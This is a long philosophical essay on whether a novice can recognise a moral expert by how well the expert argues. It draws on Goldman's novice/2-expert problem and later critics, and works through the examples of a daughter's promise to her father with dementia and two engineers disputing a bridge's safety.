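# Arguing well as evidence of moral expertise, and the problem of persuasion

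## The problem of recognising a moral expert

A moral expert is a person or system that answers moral questions correctly much more often than most people do. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato over whether moral experts exist. If they do, people who need their advice still have to find them. One proposal is to judge candidates by how well they argue, that is, whether they can explain their views, give reasons for them and answer objections. People choosing a doctor or an engineer can usually also check qualifications or past results, but these checks are much weaker for moral questions.

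Suppose a woman promised her father that she would never put him in a care home, and he now has dementia and needs constant care. One adviser tells her that the promise binds her, and another tells her that it does not. She does not trust her own view, and she has no particular reason to trust either adviser. All three agree about the father's illness, the money and what the local homes are like, so she lacks a moral judgement rather than information.

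That last supposition matters because relying on someone's knowledge of the facts is much less puzzling. Pierson and Gibert discuss the difference with McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. A student who accepts a history lecturer's claim about which Nazi was the worst relies on the lecturer's knowledge of the crimes. Someone who already has all the facts and still takes another person's word for what is right treats that person as an expert on morality itself. McGrath calls this pure moral deference, and the daughter would be doing this if she followed either adviser.

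### What an expert is

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman worked out the general form of her problem. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) defines an expert in a domain as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about it and the skill to reach true answers to new questions. An expert must meet a minimum standard, though Goldman concedes that its exact level is vague. If nearly everyone is full of false beliefs and Jones avoids a few of them, Jones does better than most people but is still not an expert. The skill matters as much as the true beliefs, since no textbook will describe this particular father and this particular promise. A reputational expert, by contrast, is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not they are right.

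Later writers have found gaps in defining expertise by true belief. Grundmann, in *Experts*, imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can answer any problem at once by asking a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can acquire any number of true mathematical beliefs this way, but he is plainly not a mathematician, so Grundmann requires experts to have more evidence than most people and to reason better from it. He does not require them to understand why their answers are true. He counts the Indian mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, even though Ramanujan grasped correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. If the same can happen in ethics, a person might judge moral questions very well but explain those judgments poorly. Explaining well would then be a possible sign of expertise, but not part of what makes someone an expert.

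Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert". He separates the primary questions of a field, the ones its students most want answered, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent people in the field make of them. Whether the promise binds the daughter is a primary question, while what Kantians and utilitarians have written about promises is a secondary one. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both, but an expert in the weak sense knows the secondary matters thoroughly and may be largely wrong about the primary ones. A weak moral expert therefore knows the arguments and positions on a moral question well, whether or not their own answer is right. The daughter could learn something from such a person, but she still wouldn't know whom to believe.

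All of this assumes that moral questions have better and worse answers. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) treats doubts about moral expertise as a difficulty for people who make that assumption, because if there are right answers, we would expect some people to be better than others at finding them. The assumption can be modest. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that even philosophers who think moral truths come from a procedure of practical reasoning allow that a person can carry out the procedure badly, which leaves room for others to carry it out well.

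### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman calls the daughter's position the novice/2-expert problem. A novice has no opinions in the domain, or does not trust them enough to use them in choosing between advisers. Scientists have an easier time judging their colleagues because they can start from their own opinions and see who shares them. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can examine someone who claims to know something and find out whether he does, and whether he could tell a pretend doctor from a real one. Translators often render *technē*, Plato's word for what the doctor has, as "knowledge", though Goldman thinks "expertise" may be closer.

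A novice who does not know the answer to a question may still be able to judge who does. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman looks for comparable evidence about intellectual experts and lists five kinds: the arguments that rival experts give for their own views and against each other's; agreement from other experts; appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials; signs of interest or bias; and past track records. All five are imperfect even in the sciences, and the last four are much weaker evidence on moral questions.

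Take agreement first. It seems obvious that a second adviser who sides with the first should make the first more credible, but Goldman shows that this depends on how the second came by her view. Let H be the claim that the promise binds the daughter, and let X and Y be two advisers who believe H. What X's opinion is worth as evidence depends on a ratio: the probability that X believes H if H is true, divided by the probability that X believes H if H is false. Learning that Y agrees multiplies this ratio by

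P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose X would believe H with probability 0.6 if H were true and 0.3 if H were false, a ratio of 2. If Y also believes H, is equally reliable and reached her view independently, the two opinions together have a ratio of 4. If instead Y goes along with X eight times out of ten, whether X is right or wrong, her agreement contributes a factor of 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the ratio stays at 2. Ten more such followers would not change it. People often take their moral views from a church, a family or a teacher, so a large group of people who agree may include few who reached their views independently, and an outsider will struggle to tell how many.

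People who have thought about ethics at length often disagree. McGrath's example for Pierson and Gibert is Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, whose theories lead them to different answers. She has also argued that on controversial moral questions we have no reason to think we are less likely to be wrong than the people who disagree with us. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* holds that supporters of gender equality and marriage equality can now reasonably reject her claim on those two issues. Even if that is correct, it seems unlikely to help with a promise to a father with dementia, where thoughtful people divide and neither side has an obvious advantage. Disagreement means that the daughter cannot just go by how many people hold each view, but it does not settle whether there are moral experts. In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be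 moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects it as a ground for doubting philosophers' expertise, although he doubts their expertise on other grounds.

Credentials have the same problem, because on Goldman's account a credential is itself a kind of agreement: the people who award it are satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and accepts the propositions they regard as fundamental. Ethics has no body whose judgement everyone accepts, and Hills (2013) observes in *Moral Testimony* that there are no accredited or universally recognised moral experts. Universities do award doctorates in moral philosophy, and a doctorate is decent evidence of weak expertise. Singer has proposed criteria along similar lines: sound logic, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, relevant factual information and time to think. McGrath objects that an undergraduate who paid attention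 in an introductory course would nearly qualify, and that professors who meet every criterion still contradict one another. Some of those professors must therefore be wrong, despite their credentials.

Evidence of bias is somewhat more useful. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Similarly, if one of the daughter's advisers owned the care home, she would have good reason to discount his advice. But evidence of bias mostly helps her decide whom to distrust. Two advisers with nothing to gain may still disagree, and a disinterested person can have poor judgement. It can also be unclear what counts as a bias in ethics. An adviser who nursed her own father at home may have learned something about such promises, or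 she may be defending her own choice, and the daughter would need some moral judgement to tell which.

The remaining evidence is track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best. He argues that novices can use them, even though scoring someone's past answers seems to require knowing the right ones, because answers that only a specialist could check at first can sometimes be checked by anyone later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a customer who could not have diagnosed a car's fault can see that the car runs after the repair.

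There seems to be no independent way to check a moral adviser's record. McGrath, talking to Pierson and Gibert, contrasts moral advisers with weather forecasters, cobblers and people who give directions, whom we can check by seeing whether it rains, whether the shoes last and whether we arrive. To find out whether Singer or Korsgaard has the better record on moral questions, we have to use our own moral judgement. Suppose the daughter moves her father and he settles in happily. This doesn't show that the adviser who thought her promise bound her was wrong, because that adviser may never have denied that he would be comfortable. Pierson infers that people with poor moral judgement will tend to pick out as experts those who agree with them, who are then likely to be poor judges too, whereas a person with no sense of direction can still discover who has one.

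McGrath regards this as a difference of degree. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence that the society is unjust, so moral views do get a little feedback from events. She also describes a partial substitute for a track record. If I have often disagreed with a friend and usually come round to her view after reflection, experience or discussion, I may reasonably think her more likely to be right about our current disagreement. The same reasoning could apply to traditions. Bentham was early in taking the suffering of animals seriously, and Mill was early on the position of women, and McGrath grants that a run of such successes would count in favour of utilitarians. Such records are useful, but they are judged by somebody's later moral opinions and are only as reliable as those opinions. The daughter may also have no history of disagreement with either adviser.

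Missing feedback may also limit how many moral experts there are. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, point out that on well-established accounts of expertise people need accurate feedback to improve, which makes a high standard of moral expertise unlikely to develop. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues that philosophers do get enough feedback. If he is right, there may be good moral judges, but the daughter was not part of whatever process trained them.

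### The credentials problem

The philosopher Michael Cholbi has turned these difficulties into a general argument, which he calls the credentials problem. It goes roughly like this:

1. What people want from a moral expert is reliable moral advice, so to recognise an expert is to recognise that her advice is reliably right.
2. Someone who is an expert herself can work out and check moral answers on her own, so she does not need the advice.
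3. Someone who does need the advice lacks the knowledge to tell whether advice about a complex case is right.
4. So the people who could recognise a moral expert have no use for one, and the people who have a use for one cannot recognise her.

The conclusion is compatible with there being plenty of moral experts. It concerns only whether anyone who needs them can find them.

In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) defends the second step by comparing laypeople with experts. A layperson ought to trust a quantum physicist about subatomic particles, but two quantum physicists typically don't need to trust each other, because each can assess what the other says. A lawyer who is wise enough not to represent herself seems to be an exception. Cholbi replies that the lawyer's stake in the case has made her judgement less reliable than usual, so for the time being she is in effect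 a non-expert consulting an expert. The third step rests on what it means to defer. A person who defers admits that she cannot fully evaluate the evidence, and she accepts the claim mainly because an expert vouches for it.

The third step needs some qualification. Cholbi himself thinks that basic moral knowledge is widespread and that few people are unaware of the presumptions against deceiving and harming others, or in favour of keeping promises. The daughter could therefore dismiss an adviser who thought that promises never mattered. But neither of her advisers thinks this. They disagree about what a promise requires once circumstances have changed this much, and her basic moral knowledge is not enough to settle that question.

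The first step is more open to attack. She wants reliable advice, but it does not follow that she has to check the advice itself. A juror who asks about a witness's eyesight gets evidence of reliability without knowing who committed the crime. If ethics had a similarly good substitute for checking the advice, the argument would fail, so the credentials problem is serious only to the extent that the substitutes are poor. Agreement, credentials, freedom from bias and track records have all turned out to be fairly poor substitutes.

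Hills replies that the general worry about finding moral experts sets the bar too high. People need an adviser who is right about the question they face, not about every moral question. For the daughter, that means someone with the right experience and good judgement, and Hills thinks such a person is perhaps not so difficult to find. This reply helps, and Cholbi also allows that moral expertise may cover only a single area, such as war or corporate accounting. A nurse who has watched dozens of families make this decision may be well worth hearing, whatever her views on other moral questions.

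But a narrower kind of expert is not necessarily easier to recognise. The daughter cannot verify the nurse's good judgement in the way she can verify her experience, and if two experienced nurses give her opposite answers, she still does not know which to trust. Ignoring everyone and trusting herself does not solve the problem either, since, as Hills points out, doubts about the reliability of moral judgement apply equally to one's own.

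The daughter can ask each adviser why. Their answers give her evidence of the first kind on Goldman's list, without an accrediting body and without waiting to see how things turn out. Goldman thinks that a listener can sometimes infer from the way a person argues that this person is the better expert, and Hills treats the ability to explain a moral claim as part of understanding why it is true. A patient who chooses a doctor for his fluent explanations may discover the mistake when the treatment fails, but very little could show the daughter afterwards that she chose badly. Her choice of adviser may therefore rest almost entirely on how she judges their reasons.

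## Goldman's inference from performance to expertise

Goldman wrote about intellectual experts in general, and his account is easiest to assess in a field where hardly anyone doubts that experts exist. Suppose a town council has to vote on whether to ban lorries from an old steel bridge. Holt, an engineer, says the bridge can no longer carry them safely, but Reyes, another engineer, says it can. One councillor knows nothing about bridges, and the two engineers' qualifications look equally good to her. She has to vote after listening to them argue for an hour.

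Many novices are worse placed than she is. Goldman points out that they often hear only an expert's conclusion, or a shortened version of the reasons in the press, while the full defence appears in a journal or at a conference that they never see.

### What a novice can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, so she may be able to check it, either at once or later. If Holt says that the council postponed the last two inspections, the councillor can look in the minutes. But if he says that a crack in the main girder will reach a dangerous length within two years, she cannot check this before tonight's vote, although anyone may be able to check it in two years by measuring the crack.

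Goldman calls a statement semantically esoteric when the novice does not understand it, usually because it uses technical vocabulary. The forecast about the crack is only epistemically esoteric, because the councillor understands it but has no way of assessing it. An engineer who explains his terms helps the novice understand his statements but not assess them, so a plain speaker may seem easier to judge than he is.

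Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up much of any expert's argument. Even if the councillor could check them all, she would still have trouble judging how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Both engineers might agree that the crack has grown. Holt takes this to show that the girder is failing, while Reyes says that such cracks often grow for a while and then stop. The councillor cannot tell which engineer is reading the evidence correctly.

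### Direct and indirect justification

The councillor might still come to a justified belief about the bridge in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, a hearer becomes justified in believing a conclusion by becoming justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support it. The councillor could say that Reyes's premises are true, that they support the conclusion that the bridge is safe, that she can assess both points herself, and that she is therefore justified in believing the conclusion.

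Goldman thinks this is hard for a novice to achieve when experts disagree, because so much of the argument is esoteric. Grundmann is more pessimistic. He argues that even when laypeople find one expert's case more convincing, their impression does not track the truth, since true scientific theories often strike them as completely counterintuitive.

In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer starts from how the expert argued, which Goldman calls her argumentative performance. The hearer thinks, "I can infer that she has more expertise than her opponent", and concludes that the expert's view is probably correct. The councillor is now reasoning about the two engineers, and she may have an opinion about which of them knows more about steel even if she has none about how steel behaves.

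This is Goldman's answer to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a novice's trust in an expert is necessarily blind because the novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman agrees that she usually lacks them. She does not know all the premises, is worse at judging what they support, and has not heard of most of the objections. But she may have her own reasons, R\*, for thinking that the expert's reasons for her conclusion, R, are good, or better than a rival expert's. Reyes's R might include strain readings and the results of a load test. The councillor's R\* might be that Reyes had an answer to everything Holt raised. The councillor has to hear some of R to acquire R\*, but she does not need to be justified in believing any of it. Goldman says that novices do not always have such reasons and may find them hard to get, but that it seems possible to have them.

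### Dialectical superiority

The main evidence Goldman has in mind is dialectical superiority, which he explains with a very one-sided debate. Whenever the first expert offers evidence for her conclusion, the second presents an ostensible rebuttal or defeater, something that appears to refute the evidence or undermine its support for the conclusion. The first never manages to do the same when the second offers evidence, so the second is dialectically superior.

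Holt might argue that the crack has lengthened since the last inspection. Reyes replies that the earlier inspectors measured it through a layer of paint and missed both ends. Holt points to rust around the bearings, and Reyes says that thickness readings show almost no loss of steel. Reyes then cites a load test in which the bridge bent less than the engineers had calculated, and Holt does not reply. The councillor cannot tell whether the paint really hid the ends of the crack, or how much a load test proves. But she can notice that Reyes answered Holt's points and that Holt did not answer hers.

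Goldman says he means more than greater debating skill. He treats the pattern as a non-conclusive sign that Reyes knows more about the question or has a better method for using what she knows. The sign is also comparative, so Reyes's performance may show that she is a better engineer than Holt without showing that she meets Goldman's minimum standard for an expert. Most real debates are less lopsided. If Reyes answers four of Holt's five points and Holt answers three of hers, Goldman gives no rule for deciding whether the difference matters.

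Goldman is more doubtful about the speed and smoothness of an expert's replies. If Reyes answers an objection quickly and Holt hesitates, this may suggest that Reyes had already considered it and Holt had not. But polish can also make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses sound well informed, and Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. Goldman concludes that indirect justification must be handled very carefully.

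### The steps of the inference

With the details filled in, the councillor's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Reyes offered an apparent rebuttal to each piece of Holt's evidence, and Holt offered none to hers.
2. The best explanation of this difference is that Reyes has more information about the question, or a better method of using it, or both.
3. So Reyes probably has more expertise on the question than Holt.
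4. The engineer with more expertise is more likely to have reached a true conclusion.
5. So Reyes's conclusion is probably the correct one.

The councillor uses inference to the best explanation when she concludes from the debate that Reyes has greater expertise. She accepts this conclusion because it would explain what she saw better than the alternatives would, so she has to consider those alternatives. Holt may be nervous, or he may have had one day to prepare while Reyes had a month. Reyes may be unusually good at thinking of things to say. If any of these explains the debate as well as greater expertise would, the councillor has little reason to credit Reyes with that expertise.

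The inference from greater expertise to a probably correct conclusion also needs some care. Suppose Reyes gets questions like this right 80% of the time and Holt 60%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, Reyes is right in about 73% of cases, which is the sort of result Goldman needs.

Now suppose that the council has three options (a ban, a weight limit or no restriction), that only one is right, and that Reyes picks it 40% of the time and Holt 30%. If their wrong choices are evenly spread, Reyes is right in only about 42% of the cases where they disagree, and Holt in about 27%. Reyes is still the better choice, but her answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The councillor cannot learn from a debate between the two whether she is in a situation like this. To conclude that Reyes is probably right, and not just more likely to be right than Holt,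 the councillor needs some assurance that at least one of the engineers is good enough, which an engineering licence might provide.

### Real rebuttals and apparent ones

The most obvious worry about the test is that the councillor cannot tell whether Reyes's rebuttals are any good. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, notes that when laypeople judge how effectively an expert responds to an opponent, "effectively" cannot mean "with sound arguments", because they cannot assess soundness. Grundmann presents the problem as a dilemma. Laypeople can observe whether someone answers objections, but a quack may do this as well as a competent expert, or better. Testing whether someone answers objections correctly is reliable, but perhaps only experts can do it.

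Goldman has already conceded part of this by calling the rebuttals "ostensible". His inference requires only that more knowledgeable engineers tend to leave fewer objections apparently unanswered, not that the councillor can recognise a sound rebuttal. Such a sign can be evidence of expertise even if some quacks display it. The councillor is also in effect relying on each engineer, who can tell a real rebuttal from a bad one, to check the other. If Reyes's story about the paint were false, Holt ought to be able to say so, and his silence is some evidence that it is true.

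This reply assumes that Holt is competent and has time to think, but Harris gives an example in which even a competent opponent struggles. A scientist publicly debates someone who believes that the Earth is flat. Only a few scientific grounds for thinking that the Earth is round are widely cited, so the flat-Earther can prepare a plausible answer to each. The scientist has a harder job, because the number of bad arguments for a flat Earth is virtually unlimited. She can rehearse answers to the most popular ones, but her opponent can meet each answer with a new rejoinder that need not fit the facts, and she may struggle to answer it on the spot. Harris concludes that in debates dialectical superiority is often arguably a sign that the winner's arguments are *unsound*.

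The example is convincing for debates in which one side can make things up without consequence, but less so for the bridge, where both engineers have to account for the same drawings and measurements and an invented thickness reading could end a career. The council could also ask for written replies, so that neither engineer is caught off guard. Harris objects that long written exchanges take laypeople a lot of effort and are easier to fake, since a pretender can use outside help, including large language models, to produce credible arguments. The test therefore seems most useful when the councillor already has some reason, from outside the debate, to think that both engineers are arguing in good faith.

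Harris discusses two suggestions by the philosopher David Matheson for improving the test by looking at more of the performance. One is to ask how well an expert "manages evidence", meaning how well she fits the separate pieces into a coherent account that bears on the question. Reyes would do well if she could explain the crack, the rust and the load test with a single story about how the bridge carries weight. Harris replies that conspiracy theorists are also good at this, or appear to be. People who believe the moon landing was a hoax point out that the flag in the photograph seems to flutter where there is no wind, and they build a grand story from such anomalies.

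Matheson also suggests looking for a willingness to consider opposing views and admit past mistakes. Harris argues that this test often favours the wrong people. Creationists appear open-minded because they challenge biologists to debates, and the biologists who refuse appear closed-minded, although they may simply have better uses for their time. Experts also have to rely on one another's results without rechecking them all, which can look like a failure to think for themselves. An expert who gave every discredited idea a full hearing in order to look better would waste effort and might end up with false beliefs.

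### Whether novices should use the test at all

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) objects to the whole project of giving novices criteria for choosing between experts. He argues that dialectical superiority separates people who know little about an issue, or argue badly, from more skilled and smoother speakers, but is of little use when both speakers are well prepared. He expects well-prepared debaters to beat genuine experts every time unless the experts are also skilled debaters, and he suspects that disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good arguments and replies.

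Levy's wider argument starts from what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgement on a question in another. A physicist who overrules epidemiologists based on his own reading of their data is usually unreliable, and his trespassing gives us a reason to discount what he says. Novices know even less than the physicist, but Levy thinks they would need a real understanding of the issues to decide who has won a technical debate without simply rewarding rhetoric. Novices who use the test therefore make the same kind of mistake as a trespasser, and their verdict is at least as unreliable.

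Goldman can reply that the councillor is only trying to work out who knows more about whether the bridge is safe, which may take less knowledge than working out whether it is. If Holt changes the subject instead of addressing the load test, an attentive listener can notice without knowing any engineering. This is a good reply, but it only covers whether Holt answers. If he does say something about the load test and Reyes says that it misses the point, the councillor has to judge engineering again, and Levy's objection applies.

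Levy also leaves room for a more limited use of the test. He accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's and can gain knowledge from them, but only by extending trust they have already placed well. The councillor presumably trusts the institution that licensed both engineers. If she is right to trust it, licensing has already excluded most quacks, and the debate may help her choose between the two engineers. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions gets no such help, because she will be comparing the wrong people. Levy's argument is strong against the idea that a novice could start with no trust in anyone and find the experts by watching them argue, but it is weaker against the councillor's use of the debate.

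In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) raises a similar problem for an argument by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who builds on work by Ava Thomas Wright. Joshi argues that laypeople cannot tell good objections from bad ones, so they are justified in trusting experts only if the experts publicly answer both. Levy replies that people who cannot judge an objection cannot judge the answer to it either, so for all they know, the expert has met a good objection with "smoke and mirrors".

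Levy proposes that laypeople often don't need to see an objection answered. They can reason that if it were any good, experts would have dealt with it by now. They are justified in this only if they are justified in believing that experts would have addressed the objection if it were worth addressing, that they would have changed their minds if it were strong enough, and that the news would have reached the public. This seems right for the main findings of climate science, which thousands of researchers examine and newspapers report. Levy concedes that this reasoning does not work for obscure topics or fine details, such as the exact date of a Bronze Age volcanic eruption.

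Levy's alternative does not work for the bridge either. Perhaps only two engineers have ever studied this girder, and no journalist would report it if one of them changed her mind. The councillor has no settled body of opinion to rely on, though she badly needs an alternative here, and watching the engineers answer each other may be the best she can do.

### How real listeners behave

So far the councillor has been an ideal observer who notices who answered what. In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) criticize Goldman and his successors for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased. They say that nobody has yet given a systematic empirical account of how novices choose experts, so they draw on Hugo Mercier's work reviewing the evidence on how people assess messages in general. According to Mercier, people check a message against what they already believe and are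 more likely to accept it if it fits. They also respond to strong arguments, sometimes even when the conclusion is unwelcome.

Even if Goldman was only describing how a novice can be justified, biased listeners are a problem for his inference, because it begins with an observation that has to be accurate. A councillor whose brother runs a haulage firm may hear Reyes's replies as devastating and fail to notice Holt's. Listeners who check a message against their own beliefs and respond to its arguments are also judging the message itself, which is closer to direct justification than to indirect. Mercier finds that people judge the source as well, for instance by its past performance, but a listener may think she is assessing Reyes's expertise when she is just agreeing with Reyes.

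An experiment on mathematics problems suggests that hearing experts exchange reasons can nevertheless help. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, gave their subjects problems from the SAT, the American university admissions test. Subjects had 60 seconds to choose between two answers, and won 50 cents if they were right and lost 50 cents if they were wrong. Before each problem the experimenters picked two participants at random to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the others to choose "a" or "b", and was free to lie. One expert shared the subjects' interest in getting the answer right. The experimenters read the statements aloud so that nobody could judge the experts by their voices, and chose new experts for every problem so that nobody could build a reputation.

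When the experts only stated their answers, subjects with lower SAT scores consistently made worse decisions than those with higher scores. When the experts could also exchange reasons, both groups improved, and the gap between them closed. Penalties for lying and a chance that someone would verify the statements had the same effect, and small penalties could work as well as large ones. Even when the experts exchanged reasons, subjects still did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones.

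This is encouraging for Goldman, but it does not test his inference on its own. Both experts had seen the answer, so they did not differ in knowledge, and the subjects had to work out which of them was honest. A subject who heard a good reason may also have followed it and seen that the answer was right, which would be direct justification. The poorer results on hard problems fit that explanation, although people would probably do worse on hard problems anyway. The councillor, by contrast, has to choose between engineers who may both be honest, using reasons she cannot follow to the end.

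### Knowing the arguments and knowing the answer

Even when the debate is honest and the listener is unbiased, a good performance does not establish that the debater is likely to be right. Experts in Goldman's strong sense are, unsurprisingly, more likely to be right. But Reyes could have answered all of Holt's points while being an expert only in Goldman's weak sense, with a thorough knowledge of the arguments and the wrong answer. Someone who has read everything on steel fatigue will almost always have a reply. The debate is good evidence that Reyes knows the arguments, but the councillor needs to know whether she is right about the bridge.

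Engineers who know the arguments well have usually also had many of their false beliefs corrected, because bridges sometimes crack or collapse and load tests sometimes give unwelcome results. The councillor can therefore reasonably expect a well-informed engineer to be fairly reliable, even though she can't check this engineer's claims. She would have much less reason to expect this in a field where people could argue well for a mistaken view all their lives without anything showing them they were wrong.

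## Whether the inference works for moral questions

Engineers learn of their mistakes from results much more often than the daughter's two advisers do, so arguing well is weaker evidence that an adviser is right than that an engineer is.

Suppose the daughter's two advisers, Marsh and Okoro, argue at her kitchen table about whether the promise binds her. Okoro says that the father's refusal to live in a care home lapsed when he could no longer understand what he was refusing. Marsh thinks the promise does bind her, because the father asked for it so that it would hold once he could not speak for himself. Neither uses technical terms, and the daughter understands every sentence, but it is less clear whether she can tell which sentences are true.

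Goldman's inference faces a problem whether moral premises are exoteric or esoteric. If they are exoteric, the novice can check them, and if she can also judge how well they support the conclusion, she can work out for herself whether the promise binds her. This is direct argumentative justification, and she no longer needs to know which adviser is the better expert. If the premises are esoteric, she can observe only the form of the exchange, such as who answered whom and who changed the subject, and a glib adviser may do well by those measures.

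According to *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, the philosopher Scott LaBarge thinks that moral truths are out of reach for ordinary people, who therefore cannot identify moral experts. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes a similar argument by Cholbi. Fake experts give bad moral reasons, but telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes moral expertise, so a non-expert who asks an adviser for reasons still can't tell whether the adviser is an expert.

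A listener who can check the premises may still need an expert if there isn't time to check them. Nguyen imagines having to decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism. His friend Samantha would give the student another chance. She reaches conclusions in moments that take him a month, and he almost always ends up agreeing with her. He could check her reasoning eventually, but he has to act today, so he defers. The daughter may be in the same position if the care home wants an answer by Friday. But Nguyen trusts Samantha because they have agreed so often, and the daughter hasn't had that experience with Marsh or Okoro.

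### Which premises the daughter can check

Most moral arguments contain some premises that a listener can check and some that she can't. Okoro's argument might go like this:

1. The father needs care day and night, and nursing him at home would ruin the daughter's health.
2. The home treats its residents well, and he would probably settle there.
3. A promise creates an obligation, but a serious enough cost can outweigh it.
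4. His refusal to live in a home lapsed when he could no longer understand what he was refusing.
5. If his refusal has lapsed, the cost to the daughter is serious enough to outweigh the promise.
6. So the promise no longer binds her.

The daughter can ask a doctor about her father's dementia and visit the home, and she doesn't need a moral expert for either. If she feels too guilty or too tired to judge well, she still doesn't need one, because she could ask a calmer friend. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira describe a teacher in a similar position. He fears that his irritation with a disruptive student will make him mark too harshly, so he asks a colleague to suggest a grade.

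She can also assess the third premise. Like nearly everyone, she knows that promises matter, and she knows that it is permissible to break a lunch date to take an injured stranger to hospital. The premise about the father's refusal is much harder for her. She understands it, but she has no settled opinion about whether refusals lapse in this way and no obvious way to find out. To assess the fifth premise, she has to weigh her own health against a promise, which is what she wanted help with.

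Marsh also accepts the first three premises. Two competent advisers will usually agree about whatever is easy to check, so they will mostly disagree about things that are hard to check. The daughter can therefore assess much of Okoro's argument, but little of what Okoro and Marsh disagree about.

The daughter can make some progress by checking what a difficult premise implies. If refusals lapse when people stop understanding them, then a patient's written refusal of a blood transfusion would seem to lapse when he falls unconscious, and she may be confident that it doesn't. Okoro could reply that the unconscious patient has no present experiences to weigh against his earlier wishes, whereas the father can still be frightened or content. This distinction is sensible, but the daughter now has to decide whether it is the right one, and she may be unable to.

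### Whether the adviser is a better judge than she is

If the facts are agreed and bias is set aside, accepting Okoro's word about the lapsed refusal would be pure moral deference. Many people find this suspicious, even if they happily defer to others about geography. Davia and Palmira explain the suspicion by arguing that the two people in such cases are epistemic peers. They use the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition, which says that people are peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias.

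In McGrath's pure cases, the two people are equally knowledgeable about the relevant facts and concepts, and their minds are working equally well. Davia and Palmira argue that the adviser therefore has no advantage, and that the person who defers goes wrong by failing to recognise a peer. Philosophers disagree about how far people should change their minds when a peer disagrees with them, but even those who favour large changes recommend meeting the peer halfway or suspending judgement, not adopting the peer's opinion wholesale.

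Davia and Palmira's argument concerns cases that a critic could use against the view that moral questions have objective answers. Such a critic cannot say that one adviser has better access to objective moral facts, because the critic is trying to cast doubt on those facts. People who believe in moral expertise can still say this, and Davia and Palmira do not deny that moral experts exist.

Kelly's definition also mentions familiarity with arguments, so Goldman's inference can still work in some cases. If Okoro has spent years studying arguments about promises and dementia, she and the daughter are not peers when the conversation begins, and Okoro's arguing well is evidence of the difference between them. But the daughter learns each argument that Okoro explains, so the more Okoro explains, the less the daughter can justify deferring to her for knowing more arguments. Okoro may still be better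 at weighing those arguments, but the conversation is weaker evidence of that than of her familiarity with them.

### Using one's own judgement to find a better judge

Nguyen offers outsiders a way to recognise superior judgement by starting from success they can already recognise. In what he calls an obvious domain, ordinary people can tell when someone has succeeded, as Goldman's customer does when the repaired car runs. In a subtle domain they cannot, and Nguyen admits that he couldn't tell a good proof in number theory from machine-made garbage. Outsiders may still have good grounds for trusting experts in a subtle domain if it is linked to an obvious one. Particle physics is subtle, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

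A cognitive island is a subtle domain that is also isolated, meaning that it has no links of this kind. People need some expertise in such a domain to recognise expertise in others. Nguyen considers morality one of the most likely candidates, though he does not try to prove that it is one. He also accepts that domains can be more or less isolated. If social unrest is some evidence of injustice, as McGrath suggests, then morality is not completely isolated, but such evidence does not help the daughter.

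This might seem to confirm Cholbi's claim that people who need a moral expert can't recognise one. Nguyen replies that Cholbi considers only complete novices and full experts, but most people who seek moral advice are neither. The daughter doesn't trust her opinion about the promise, but she is confident in many of her other moral opinions and can use them to assess an adviser.

Two of Nguyen's examples show how she might do this. In one, an academic adviser, Scott, keeps challenging a student's considered moral views with new arguments. The student usually finds these arguments better than his own and changes his mind, and his earlier views come to look naive. In the other, someone has strong moral intuitions but can't explain why they vary between similar cases, and worries that they are incoherent. Her friend Judith shares the intuitions and consistently explains them better than she can.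 Nguyen thinks that the student has reason to regard Scott as more expert than himself, and that Judith's friend has reason to think Judith understands more deeply.

Scott's student avoids the dilemma. He assesses many of Scott's arguments directly and infers from the results that Scott is the better judge, which gives him some reason to defer to Scott about a question he can't assess. That reason is only as good as his assessments, since a merely persuasive adviser would also keep changing the student's mind. He also needs time to hear many arguments. The daughter hears very few in one evening with Marsh and Okoro, and most of them concern the question on which she trusts herself least.

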